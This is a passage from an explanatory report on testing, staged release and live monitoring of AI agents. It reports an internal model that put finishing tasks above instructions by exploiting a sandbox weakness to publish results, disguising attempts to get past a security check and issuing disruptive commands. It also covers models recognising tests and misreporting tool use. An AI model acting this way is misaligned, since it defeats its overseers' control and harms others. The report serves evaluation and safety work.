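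Repeated trials are more useful when the team only wants to know whether the agent has become worse on the tasks in the suite, because the tasks are fixed and the remaining noise comes from differences between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running programming agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a drop of 3 points in a single run could be pure chance.

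Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, but it did not remove the variation between runs. Two such runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and made its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, a team needs about nine full runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. Nine runs of 500 tasks come to 4,500 trials per version.

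### Averages and smaller suites

A test suite's total score can stay level while performance on one kind of task falls sharply. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of two small models and tested each on three tasks with 30 cases apiece. For Qwen 2.5, the rules raised the number of correct data extractions from 4 to 22 but cut the number of acceptable answers with citations from 26 to 9. Its total across all three tasks went from 50 of 90 to 48. The same rules slightly raised Llama 3's number of acceptable answers with citations, from 19 to 22. The models are old and each case ran only once, but the fall from 26 to 9 is unlikely to be chance. The result supports Anthropic's decision to test each change of instructions separately on each model and to keep separate scores for different kinds of task.

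Test suites large enough to detect small changes are slow and expensive, so teams look for ways to run only part of them. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The researchers used 287 past runs to choose questions and fit their models, then tested how well partial runs predicted the full score in 287 later runs.

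The most accurate method chose each question based on the answers so far. With 200 questions, 38.5% of the benchmark, its estimates were off by an average of 1.03 points, compared with 1.79 points for 200 questions drawn at random. Meta instead adopted a fixed set of questions spread evenly from easy to hard, which had an average error of about 1.4 points. A fixed set is easier to run and lets developers compare versions question by question. It also worked almost as well, without adjustment, on five other families of agents.

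She and Lin warn that they measured errors in scores and rankings, not missed regressions or mistaken release decisions. If errors of 1.4 points on average were normally distributed and independent, two versions with identical full scores would appear at least 3 points apart in about 23% of comparisons. Versions tested on the same questions should share some of the error, so the real figure may be lower, but nobody has measured it. The full score is also an imperfect reference because it comes from a single noisy run.

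One method that She and Lin tested is especially bad at finding regressions because it skips questions whose results have been stable and reuses the old verdicts. If the agent starts to fail a question it has always passed, the harness may never rerun that question. Fixed and random subsets have a milder form of this problem. If a bug breaks three of the 519 questions, a random subset of 200 will miss all three 23% of the time. The full suite will include them, but its score will fall by only 0.6 points, so developers have to look at individual questions to notice the bug. A sensible arrangement is to run the subset after small changes and the full suite before a release, with the tests for the most serious past failures in both.

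### Tests unlike real use

More trials would not have exposed the caching bug if every session ran without a break. Tests often omit things that real users do, such as leaving a session overnight, interrupting the agent during a tool call, pasting in half a document or changing their minds. The kettle customer wrote again after a week, while a simulated customer usually replies at once. A test can imitate a long pause by moving the system's clock forward, but only if someone realises that the pause matters.

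One solution is to draw tests from real use. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists test sets that don't reproduce the patterns of live traffic as a common mistake. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for replaying that traffic. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write its own. Graders then count how often the new replies contain each kind of misconduct. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on live conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

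*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with outcomes for several GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For behaviours that could be compared with these tests and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, and the usual tests 54%. OpenAI gives the median error in the predicted frequencies as a factor of 1.5.

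The results look weaker when compared with an even simpler forecast, that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better overall. Among the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, the replay was closer for eight. Those are the ones that matter for finding regressions, but a developer doesn't know in advance which they will be.

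The replay also underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product, particularly in how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

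Replaying past runs to test a new version is very difficult for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a run. Repeating those calls on live systems would be dangerous, and the files and websites have usually changed since. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools when it replayed 120,000 runs of coding agents used by its employees. It gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. A judge then mistook simulated runs for real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6% without these resources, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart.

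Even an accurate replay covers only part of what can go wrong. The main experiments regenerated a single reply, so they could not detect damage that builds up over many turns, as happened when Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning. They also excluded conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and the company still uses adversarial tests for those. Past conversations also can't show how people will use a new tool, such as one for changing bank details.

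### When a model recognises a test

Realistic tests also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When GPT-5.2 had to judge where conversations came from, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It gave that label to almost all the material from traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench.

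These figures show that the model can usually tell the two apart when asked, but not that it acts differently. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a small pilot study, tested for a difference in behavior by presenting the same 20 requests as part of an evaluation, as part of a deployment, or with neutral wording. In one model trained to follow instructions, the odds of a refusal were about 1.6 times as high with the evaluation wording as with the neutral wording, but not clearly higher than with the deployment wording, so the model may have been reacting to any extra context. A base model, which had not had that training, refused less often with the evaluation wording than with the deployment wording. The effect evidently varies between models, but 20 requests are too few to say how much.

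A test suite can miss a regression if the new version of an agent recognises tests more often than the old version did. The agent's conduct in the tests could then improve while its conduct with customers gets worse. If both versions recognise tests equally often, comparing them may still be informative. Changes in recognition matter most for behaviour the agent can adjust, such as asking for permission or admitting a failure, because recognising a test doesn't enable an agent to fix a bug that is beyond its abilities.

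A developer can look for signs in a model's output that it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with prompts from real use by how often the model says it is being tested. The rates were similar except in tests where prompts tried to bypass the model's safeguards. The developers expected more such statements there because the model sometimes points out the attempt. They caution that a model may recognise a test without saying so. A rise in these statements between versions is therefore a good reason to distrust an improved score, but their absence is only weak reassurance.

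## Widening access and autonomy in stages

Anthropic's tests missed the caching bug in Claude Code partly because few of them left a session idle for an hour, and no team can anticipate every such condition. Many developers therefore release an agent in stages. They begin where a mistake can do little harm and give the agent more users, permissions or time without supervision only after it meets criteria they set beforehand.

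Suppose the refund shop wants to raise its agent's limit from $100 to $1,000. The stages below largely follow the pipeline that Qi and colleagues recommend in their survey. The shop has added a waiting period because its payments take days to settle.

| Stage | What enters | What the shop measures | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of known failures | The new version and every incident-derived test | Repeated failures, forbidden tool calls | No serious past failure recurs |
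| Simulation | Invented customers, outages and hostile messages in a copy of the shop | Wrong refunds, broken rules, size of losses | Serious failures stay below a preset limit |
| Shadow run | Live requests, with refunds recorded but not sent | Differences from what staff did | Staff review the differences and find no serious error |
| Canary release | A small share of live requests, with real refunds | Payment records, complaints, tool errors, staff corrections | A fixed number of runs without a stop condition |
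| Waiting period | No customers beyond the canary group | Late rejections, disputed payments, new complaints | Every canary refund has settled |
| Wider release | More customers, a step at a time | The same, plus load on staff and services | Each step meets the criteria again |
| Rollback | Any version that meets a stop condition | Whether the old version works, and what the new one left behind | A repaired version starts again at replay |

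Qi and colleagues would stop a version at the replay stage if it repeated a serious past failure or broke a hard rule. For simulation, they describe a rule of thumb among teams with safety-critical agents that catastrophic events should occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs on high-risk scenarios. Those scenarios are harder than ordinary requests, so the figure does not predict how often the agent will fail in live use.

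The shop should write down its criteria before it sees any results, because a team that has just watched a promising week will easily find reasons to continue. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes sorting changes into risk tiers at this point. Rewording a message would be low risk, changing how the agent retrieves its memory medium, and changing its financial permissions high. The tier determines the size and length of the canary and who has to approve it. Nobody has yet tried Lonkar's full scheme on a real agent.

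If a release gate compares each version only with the previous one, an agent can slowly get worse. A gate that allows a loss of one percentage point per release could allow a loss of ten points over ten releases. Lonkar proposes comparing the agent's most important abilities with a fixed reference version instead, which the team may replace only after testing the new reference against the old one. If ε is the allowed loss against the current reference and ρ is the allowed loss at each replacement, an approved version can be worse than the original by at most ε + Σρ, provided the tests' error bounds hold and the mix of tasks stays the same. For example, a team that allows two points against its reference and one point at each of three replacements has accepted a possible loss of five points.

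### What a shadow run leaves out

A shadow run gives the agent real requests without letting its actions take effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this arrangement passive because the new system logs what it would have done while the existing one stays in control. At the shop, staff keep issuing refunds above $100 while the harness records what the agent would have paid.

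Real requests can expose faults that a simulation misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to agents that control a robot or a simulated body, first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode. The shadow stage found an average of 17 more cases of drift from policy in each round of the experiment. It also found eight cases of unstable retries, a fault that depends on live timing and never appeared in the sandbox.

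Problems start with the first action that would have changed something. Suppose a customer reports that a $400 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool. The harness blocks the call but has to return something to the model. If it returns "request accepted", the agent carries on as if the money were on its way, and the run can't include a late rejection like the one that spoiled the kettle refund. If the harness ends the run there, the later steps go untested. Meanwhile, a staff member writes to the customer, so the customer next replies to that person and not to the agent.

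A shadow run therefore can't show whether the agent would notice a wrong refund, report it or make it worse. It also can't reproduce two copies of the agent paying the same customer, because neither copy makes real payments. A second model could simulate the missing results, as in OpenAI's replays of coding runs, but the test then depends on how accurate the simulation is. Shadow runs can test a read-only agent almost completely, but for an agent that changes records they mainly test the first important decision, which at the shop is whether to pay a refund, to whom and how much.

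Supervised action fills some of the gap. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, places it between shadow mode and limited autonomy. The agent shows a preview of each change, a person approves it, and software then checks the result and can reverse the change. The agent's actions now have real consequences, but people do not reliably reject the bad ones. In the human-in-the-loop condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw 238 permission prompts for actions that went beyond the task and approved 96 of them, or 40%. A shop that counts every approved refund as correct would overestimate its agent's accuracy.

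### Canary release, waiting and rollback

In a canary release, the agent acts on its own for a small group. Commey suggests giving a new prompt 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if quality or user satisfaction falls. Lonkar also lists limits on the tools available, the number of tool calls, the data the agent may read, and the time and money it may use. Each canary needs a stop condition and a named person with the authority to stop it. The agent must also stay the same throughout, because if it rewrites its own instructions on the second day, the first day's results are for a different version.

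Some failures take longer than 48 hours to appear. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns of the agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. The refund agent tells customers to expect their money in three to five days, so a two-day canary would end before anyone could complain that it had not arrived. The shop therefore keeps the canary group unchanged until the payments have settled.

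Wider release can itself cause faults by increasing the load. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon et al., 2026) measured how many simultaneous agent sessions a company's own servers could handle. With sessions recorded from real agents running benchmark tasks, the best number of simultaneous sessions was about half of what public recordings had suggested, and throughput was about 60% of what they had suggested. A shop that planned its capacity from the public recordings would get more timeouts as it added customers, and agents sometimes invent results after a timeout.

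Rolling back an agent is harder than rolling back a conventional program because more has to be restored. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration, since an old model may not work with newer data definitions or search indexes. Lonkar also recommends saving a copy of the agent's memory before the release. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, rollback under simulated sensor noise succeeded in only 78% of attempts on average, which is a good reason to rehearse it. Even after a successful rollback, the shop still has to ask customers to return any money the new version sent them by mistake.

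An agent can also lose permissions without failing outright. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* proposes returning an agent to shadow mode after a rise in unsupported actions or a change in what the monitoring records. By the same reasoning, the refund agent should go back to an earlier stage when it gets a new model from the supplier.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A canary without failures only puts an upper bound on the agent's failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million runs. A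 team that adopts the 0.1% limit for catastrophic events therefore needs about 3,000 simulated runs without a catastrophe to support the claim that its agent meets the limit.

The same formula gives the chance that a canary will reveal a particular failure. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it in a week of 1,000 runs a day is 1 − 0.9999^7,000, or about 50%. If a shop misses it and expands to 20,000 refunds a day, the failure will occur about twice a day.

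| Clean canary runs | Example | Failures per million still plausible | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure would have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% of 150 refunds a day, for two days | 95,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 5% of 20,000 refunds a day, for one day | 3,000 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 runs a day for three days | 1,000 | 26% |
| 7,000 | 1,000 runs a day for a week | 430 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 runs a day for 30 days | 100 | 95% |

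Under Commey's suggested range, a large shop would get between 1,000 and 4,000 runs, but a shop with 150 refunds a day would get at most 30. Small companies should end a canary after a set number of runs rather than after a fixed time.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the team notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, 3,000 runs without an alarm are still consistent with 2,000 failures per million. The runs must also resemble later use. A canary in March is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the December rush, and if the payment service worked all week, the canary never tested an outage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that the guarantees from failure-free audits of multi-step agents rest on assumptions that the audits do not test.

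Restarting the count after each failure weakens the evidence further. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the shop wants 3,000 clean runs in a row. Each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. If the shop makes a small repair after every failure that doesn't lower the failure rate, then restarts the count, it has a better than even chance of a clean series within 14 attempts.

Most canary releases reveal some failures, usually of kinds the team already knows and can tolerate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore sets an upper limit on the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The limit is updated as results come in, and with high probability the true chance never exceeds it at any point during testing. A team can therefore check the limit after every run and stop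 testing once it is low enough, which an ordinary 95% confidence interval does not allow. In its simplest form, the method assumes independent inputs from one unchanging source, so the limit may not hold when the inputs change, as they might in December.

The number of clean trials needed before approving a system depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a system is unsafe and judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe system would do harm once in 100 trials, the regulator needs 915 clean trials before approving it. The requirement rises to 9,204 if it would do harm once in 1,000 trials, and to 92,097 if once in 10,000. These numbers are about three times what the rule of three gives.

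Evidence from a canary is good enough for wrong refunds. If one refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person and none exceeds $1,000, the shop loses at most 10 cents per refund on average and can budget for it. It could not budget for an agent that deletes all its customer records. A canary can reveal that failure only if the agent actually deletes the records, and showing that this happens less than once in a million runs would require about three million runs without a deletion. At 1,000 runs a day, that would take more than eight years, far longer than any version will stay in use.

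A small canary release can still cause large damage. An agent that handles only 5% of refunds can delete the whole database if its token allows it. Staging limits how many people are exposed to a new version, and it can show that common failures have become uncommon under the conditions tested, but it cannot show that a rare, irreversible failure will not happen. A company has to guard against such a failure by withholding the permission, delaying the action or keeping backups the agent cannot reach.

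### How companies limit their agents

Most companies that described their agents to researchers in 2025 tightly limited what the agents could do on their own. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so many of these systems are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows than to what it calls agents. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox.

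The interviewed teams limited permissions in several ways. One agent could read production systems and write bug reports for engineers but could not change anything. Others worked in a sandbox, where software checked their output before release. Many teams started with their own employees, since mistakes did less harm there and experts were available. But 15 of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks, so they would struggle to carry out even the replay stage. They relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring instead.

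These percentages describe a small group. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks and present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is across the industry. Agents have also improved a good deal since 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did rather than self-reports. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Some of the riskiest calls may have been tests.

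In the study's data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. That is a reasonable reading for programming, where a user can usually reverse a bad edit. But interruption is a poor substitute for approval when the action is a payment, because the money may be gone before anyone reacts.

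Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only 0.1% of turns lasted longer than about 45 minutes. METR, by comparison, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, and users may have good reason to limit an agent to tasks it completes more than half the time.

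Newer evidence suggests that people are using agents more, but it does not clearly show that limits on agents have loosened. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose highest level of autonomy lets an agent act without confirmation, but the developers have not moved any class of action to that level. The agents can read logs and edit files in a user's project freely, but must always ask before submitting a workflow.

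Other designs also set autonomy by action instead of giving each agent one level. Under the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), agents can read everywhere without approval, need approval to change production, and cannot delete anything there. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. Setting autonomy by action reflects an agent's record better than a single trust score does, since 10,000 correct lookups are no evidence that an agent can safely delete a volume.

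### OpenAI's long-running model

A limited release at OpenAI in 2026 revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) discusses an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring.

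Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. On one task, its user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for public submissions, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that blocked outside access, then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not make the result private again. Other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

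On another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt to get past the check, and said openly that it was doing so in both its messages to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

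OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to keep following instructions during long runs, when its models had been worse at remembering them. A new monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access. When it published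 its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI has not published failure rates from before or after the changes, or any sample sizes, including the number of environments the replay covered. It also hasn't published what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it paused harmless work. If the replay had covered 30 environments without a serious miss, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misses at about one in 10. OpenAI notes that the model did not always attempt the same action again, so in some replays there may have been nothing to catch. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures and concluded that such results cannot support a claim about rates without a count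 and a sampling rule. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a limited release can expose problems that tests miss, but much weaker evidence of how well the repairs work.

### Patching failures without removing the cause

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing an account of the episode. But he objected that the repairs don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the model puts finishing its task above its instructions and its user's obvious wishes. He doubted that the model broke out of its sandbox because it had forgotten a rule. He had hoped OpenAI would report that the model now rarely attempts such things, but OpenAI reported that its safeguards catch more of the attempts.

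If Mowshowitz is right, each repair works only until a more capable model finds a way around it that nobody foresaw. Developers who use staged release to "patch the marginal issue over and over" would keep getting reassuring results while the danger grew. He also raises the possibility that further training could teach a model to hide its attempts. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation, which gave the objection some force.

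OpenAI can answer that it changed the model's training as well as adding a monitor. It reports that better results on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in live use, which would be unlikely if the training had fixed only the exact cases in the tests. There is also no dependable way to remove such a tendency completely. Mowshowitz suggests that the right response might be to abandon the training run and start again, but he concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. Until someone finds a better method, a small release that the developer can stop is a comparatively safe way to learn that the tendency exists. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also favours careful measurement and an engineering approach over alarm.

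This reply is a better argument for restoring limited access under close monitoring than for giving the model more users or wider permissions. To support a wider release, OpenAI would need to measure how often the model attempts forbidden actions, including blocked attempts, on long tasks unlike those in the original incidents. A large drop in attempts would suggest that the training had addressed the cause, though the developers would still have to rule out that the model had learned to hide them. If the number of attempts stayed the same and only the share caught rose, safety would depend on the monitor, and OpenAI would have to retest it with each more capable model.

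## Monitoring live runs

After full release, the refund agent will encounter requests and outages that didn't occur in its tests or canary release. Nobody can read 20,000 conversations a day to find the failures, so the shop has to decide which runs to examine and how closely.

### One refund from the log to the test suite

Suppose the shop has raised the agent's limit to $1,000. A customer who bought a $210 food mixer and a $30 spare jug writes that the jug arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, refunds $240 instead of $30, and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

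Alongside the trace, the harness logs the time and cost of each step and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. The shop will need these versions if the agent's behaviour changes. Each payment request includes the run's identifier, so code can later match the payment service's records to the run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) argues for a standard trace format and points to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, which now has conventions for agents.

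Code then checks every run against fixed rules. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes such checks on allowed actions, arguments and unusual sequences of calls. For the shop, the code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, the refund does not exceed the order's price, the order has had only one refund, and the payment record matches the agent's message. The $240 refund passes all four checks.

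A model judge reads only a selection of runs. The shop sends it every refund above $200, every run with a tool error and every run in which the customer contradicted the agent. The shop also sends a random 1% of the remaining runs to find out what these criteria miss. The judge gets the trace, the policy and a narrow question: does the refund cover only the items the customer reported as damaged? It flags the mixer as an item the customer had not reported.

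Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, describe a real error that simple rules can miss. Their data-analysis agent had to test whether average listing prices differed between New York's boroughs. It retrieved the averages and standard deviations but not the number of listings, and used five, the number of boroughs, as the sample size. The code ran without an error, but the result was meaningless. An answer now passes their nightly tests only if code confirms the numbers and a majority of three model judgements approve the method.

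At the shop, a staff member reads the flagged trace, confirms the mistake and assigns it to a category. Jarmak recommends drawing such categories from a team's own traces, but concedes that there is little evidence for the method and that nobody has tested the usual advice to start with 100 traces. The reviewer also searches for similar cases. *ProbeAgent* distinguishes an explanation of one run from a description of a pattern across several. If the agent has refunded undamaged items 50 times, staff need to read only a few of those runs closely. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) automates the choice of which runs to read by grouping similar failures and picking varied examples.

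The confirmed failure becomes two test tasks, one in which only the jug is cracked and another in which the mixer is broken too and a full refund is correct. Jackson and Khan warn that if developers adjust an agent to fix particular test failures, the tests will measure memorisation. The shop can reduce this risk by showing developers some of the confirmed cases and withholding the rest until they have finished the repair.

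### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome checks | Missing, duplicate or wrongly recorded payments | A permitted payment for the wrong item |
| Retries and loops | A failing tool, or an agent that is stuck | Mistakes that produce no error |
| Cost and length | A sudden change in how the agent works | Whether the result is right |
| Escalations to staff | Requests the agent cannot handle, outages | Cases the agent should have handed over but kept |
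| Customer corrections | Misunderstandings during the conversation | Errors the customer cannot see |
| Complaints | Harm of kinds nobody anticipated | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

A customer who has received $210 too much is unlikely to complain, so an agent judged by complaints will look stricter than it is. Anthropic adds that few users give feedback, and they rarely explain what went wrong.

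Run length is easy to misread. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install research software, the two models with the longest runs averaged about 58 steps but did worse than one that averaged 44.5. Failed runs did contain more repeated attempts to install and build the software. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of catching failures before, during and after a run. Failed programming runs tended to be shorter than successful ones, while length hardly mattered in customer service. A team therefore has to learn what is normal for its own agent.

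Monitoring predicts failures better when it uses signals from both the agent and the user. *TRACER* (2026) uses the uncertainty in both sides of a conversation. Removing the agent's signals cut its average advantage over the best rival method by about 85%, and removing the user's signals cut it by about 70%.

### Drift

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's inputs, behaviour or results compared with a reference period. To detect it, the shop compares each signal in new runs with a recorded baseline. The baseline should stay fixed for a while, like the reference version at a release gate, so that the shop notices a slow rise.

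Suppose the agent normally hands 4% of refunds to staff. With 20,000 refunds a day, chance gives the daily rate a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 20,000), or 0.14 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline would go off on any day above about 4.4%. A rise to 4.3% would usually stay below that line, so the shop can also accumulate small excesses, a method from factory quality control:

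S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 4.15)

x_t is the percentage on day t, and the extra 0.15 above the baseline allows for ordinary variation. If the rate stays at 4.3%, the sum grows by about 0.15 a day and passes an alarm limit of 0.6 on about the fifth day. Sundays may differ from Mondays for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the limits should come from past weeks as well as the formula. At a shop with 150 refunds a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so even a doubling of the rate to 8% would not reach the three-deviation line on an average day.

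Watching more signals produces more false alarms. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at FlowX.AI, 2026) describes their company's system, which compares nine quality scores with their baselines. If each score independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, at least one alarm would go off on 37% of days when nothing had changed. The paper reports no measurements of how well the system detects drift. Its example of an AI agent for insurance uses invented figures, and even with those, the repaired agent scores 0.88 for correctness, below the target of 0.90.

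Once an alarm goes off, the shop has to find out whether the inputs, the tools or the model changed. Before Christmas, for example, expensive goods might make up a larger share of returns. Suppose 2% of refund requests below $100 and 12% of larger ones normally go to staff. If larger requests grow from 20% to 30% of the total, the overall share going to staff rises from 4% to 5%, even though the agent treats each kind of request as before. Checking the rate separately for small and large requests would show that only the mix of requests had changed.

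A changed tool usually causes errors, slow responses or unfamiliar results in calls to one service, and an engineer can often reproduce the problem by calling that service directly. To check for a changed model, the shop can rerun a fixed set of tasks with recorded tool results, so that the inputs and tools stay the same. If the pass rate falls by more than chance would explain, the model or harness has probably changed. The logged versions help show which, but a fault in the supplier's servers, like those Anthropic had in 2025, can change the output without a new version number.

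### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100 runs in a million are bad. A judge that catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will find 95 of the 100. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 good runs, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 10,000 alarms are real. If π is the share of bad runs, s the share of them the judge catches and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

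sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

A shop with 20,000 refunds a day reaches a million in 50 days. Its staff would have to read about 200 alarms a day to find two bad refunds, and would probably soon stop reading carefully. A judge that caught every bad run would add only five real alarms to the 10,000 raised over those 50 days. For half the alarms to be real, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one good run in 10,500.

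The table compares several ways to use the same judge. It assumes that the riskiest 5% of runs contain 80 of the 100 bad ones, and that a second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes.

| Arrangement | Runs judged | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Random 5% | 50,000 | 5 | 500 | 0.9% |
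| Riskiest 5% | 50,000 | 76 | 499 | 13% |
| Every run, with a second check of alarms | 1,000,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Riskiest 5%, with a second check of alarms | 50,000 | 72 | 5 | 94% |

Risk-based sampling finds most of the bad runs for a twentieth of the cost of judging every run, but only if the shop knows which runs are riskiest. The other 20 bad runs are among the 950,000 runs outside the sample, and a random 1% of those would probably include none of them. The shop should therefore still apply cheap outcome checks to every run.

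The second check needs a different source of evidence. Asking the same model again with another prompt might repeat half of the false alarms, leaving about 5,000 instead of 100. Răduță and colleagues claim that the share of errors that escapes every layer of checks is the product of the layers' miss rates, but this holds only if the layers fail independently. They recognise that model judges can share the blind spots of the model they check, so they add code that looks for each extracted value in the source document. The shop could similarly compare its refunds with the warehouse's records of damaged returns.

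The 95% and 1% are estimates. In one safety experiment, Jackson and Khan found that a model's labels differed so much from their own that they reviewed the responses by hand. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 2%, the first row would have 20,000 false alarms. The shop therefore has to calibrate the judge on many ordinary good runs as well as known failures.

### Detection time and damage time

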